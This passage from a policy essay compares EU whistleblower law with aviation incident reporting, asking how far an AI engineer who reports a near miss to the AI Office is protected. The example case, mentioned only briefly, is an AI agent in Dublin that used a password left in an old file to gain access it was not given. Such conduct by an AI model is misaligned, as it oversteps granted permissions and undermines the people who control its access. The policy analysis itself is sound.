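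These are examples, so a signatory has committed to the culture but not to every item on the list. It could argue that clear messages from its leadership and regular staff surveys are enough to meet the measure. This makes little difference to internal channels in the EU, where the Directive already requires companies with 50 or more workers to have them, but it matters more for staff in countries without such a law.

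A signatory that dismissed the engineer for writing to the AI Office would still find it very hard to claim a healthy risk culture. The example on retaliation also fits her case better than the Directive does, because it concerns information about systemic risks and does not require anyone to have broken the law. However, the company makes this commitment to the regulator. The AI Office could consider her dismissal when judging whether the company complies with Article 55, but the Code gives her no right to compensation or to her old job.

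The Commission's report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which deals with who is responsible for risk, because that measure most needs clarification. The report therefore gives signatories less help with Measure 8.3, and little precise guidance to an engineer who wants to know how much Measure 8.3 protects her.

### The engineer and the airline captain

The captain who took the wrong taxiway on 1 March and the engineer in Dublin each know about an event that harmed nobody, but the law treats them differently on four points.

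| Question | Captain | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the person report? | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| Must somebody have broken the law? | No, a safety risk is enough | Yes, or the person must reasonably suspect it |
| Does the law forgive the person's own honest mistakes? | Mostly | No |
| Does the person hear back? | General news for all staff | Personal feedback, normally within three months |

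The duty to report is a burden for the captain, but it also protects him socially. He can tell his colleagues that he had no choice, and they know that the controller had to report too. The engineer, by contrast, has to decide to go over her manager's head, and she may be the only one who does. If her report leads the AI Office to send the company an awkward letter, her colleagues may see her as disloyal.

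The captain's report describes an event, and the airline may find that everybody followed the rules and that a chart was confusing. Because of the breach requirement, the engineer has to accuse her employer of an infringement, or at least suggest one, to be sure of protection. Many engineers who are worried about a model but think their company is honest will not want to do that.

Suppose the engineer had left the password in the old file herself. Aviation law bars an airline from using the captain's report against him, short of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Directive protects the act of reporting, but under Article 21(4) other liability remains, so the company could discipline her for leaving the password there. It would have to prove that this was the real reason, which would be difficult if other employees had done the same and gone unpunished. Even so, her safest course would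 be to delete the file and say nothing, which is what aviation's rules are meant to prevent.

The engineer is better off than the captain on feedback. The Directive defines feedback as information about the action the authority has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. National authorities must give this feedback, and the AI Office has promised to do so. The office has made no such promise to companies that report serious incidents, so the engineer may learn more about its response than her employer would after a formal report. But the feedback goes only to her, not to other developers.

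### What is known about AI workers

In 2025 AIWI surveyed insiders at the leading AI companies and concluded that they urgently needed a specialised channel. One insider wanted a place where sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI's announcement quotes two people and doesn't give the number of participants, so it doesn't show how common this view is. AIWI also campaigns for better whistleblowing rules. The remark suggests that, unlike the captain, the insider worried less about confessing a mistake than about being allowed to speak at all.

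Contracts are one reason for that worry. In 2024 the American senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its non-disclosure agreements might hinder whistleblowing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The Directive directly addresses this problem, but only for the people it covers. An engineer in San Francisco would have to rely on American law, even if she had the same contract as a colleague in Dublin.

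The most recent evidence comes from the wiki case, in which four people anonymously told Reuters about internal resistance to a closer investigation. OpenAI partly disputes their account. The case suggests that some insiders will talk if they can stay anonymous, but it doesn't show that the company would have punished these four, and it isn't known whether any of them had contacted the AI Office. Neither the survey nor the wiki case measures how often AI companies retaliate.

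### The case for relying on whistleblower law

One could argue that engineers at a handful of AI companies need strong whistleblower law rather than a scheme modelled on aviation. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, so she has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator. The Directive covers retaliation by employers in more detail than the aviation regulation does. The most valuable thing she knows may also be that her company is hiding something. A system designed to avoid blame is poorly suited to such a report, because the remedy may be to hold the company responsible.

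Koivula and Koch cite evidence that whistleblowing works in other industries. The SEC's programme has recovered more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. The comparison with AI is loose because the SEC, unlike the AI Office, pays whistleblowers, and because financial fraud is usually illegal, while much of what worries AI engineers is legal.

The argument is convincing for cover-ups. If OpenAI's legal advisers did discourage an investigation of the wiki, a protected letter to the AI Office would have been more useful than any confidential safety database. The argument is weaker for the agent in Dublin, because nobody there has hidden anything and the company may have broken no law. Most early warnings are probably like the Dublin case, and a voluntary channel for near misses, as several researchers have proposed, would suit them better.

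Whistleblower law could also move closer to aviation's rules without copying them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect workers who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Under a similar European rule, the engineer would not have to find an infringement, but she would still have to show that an agent using a stolen password was a substantial danger. The rule would not help her if the password in the old file was her own.
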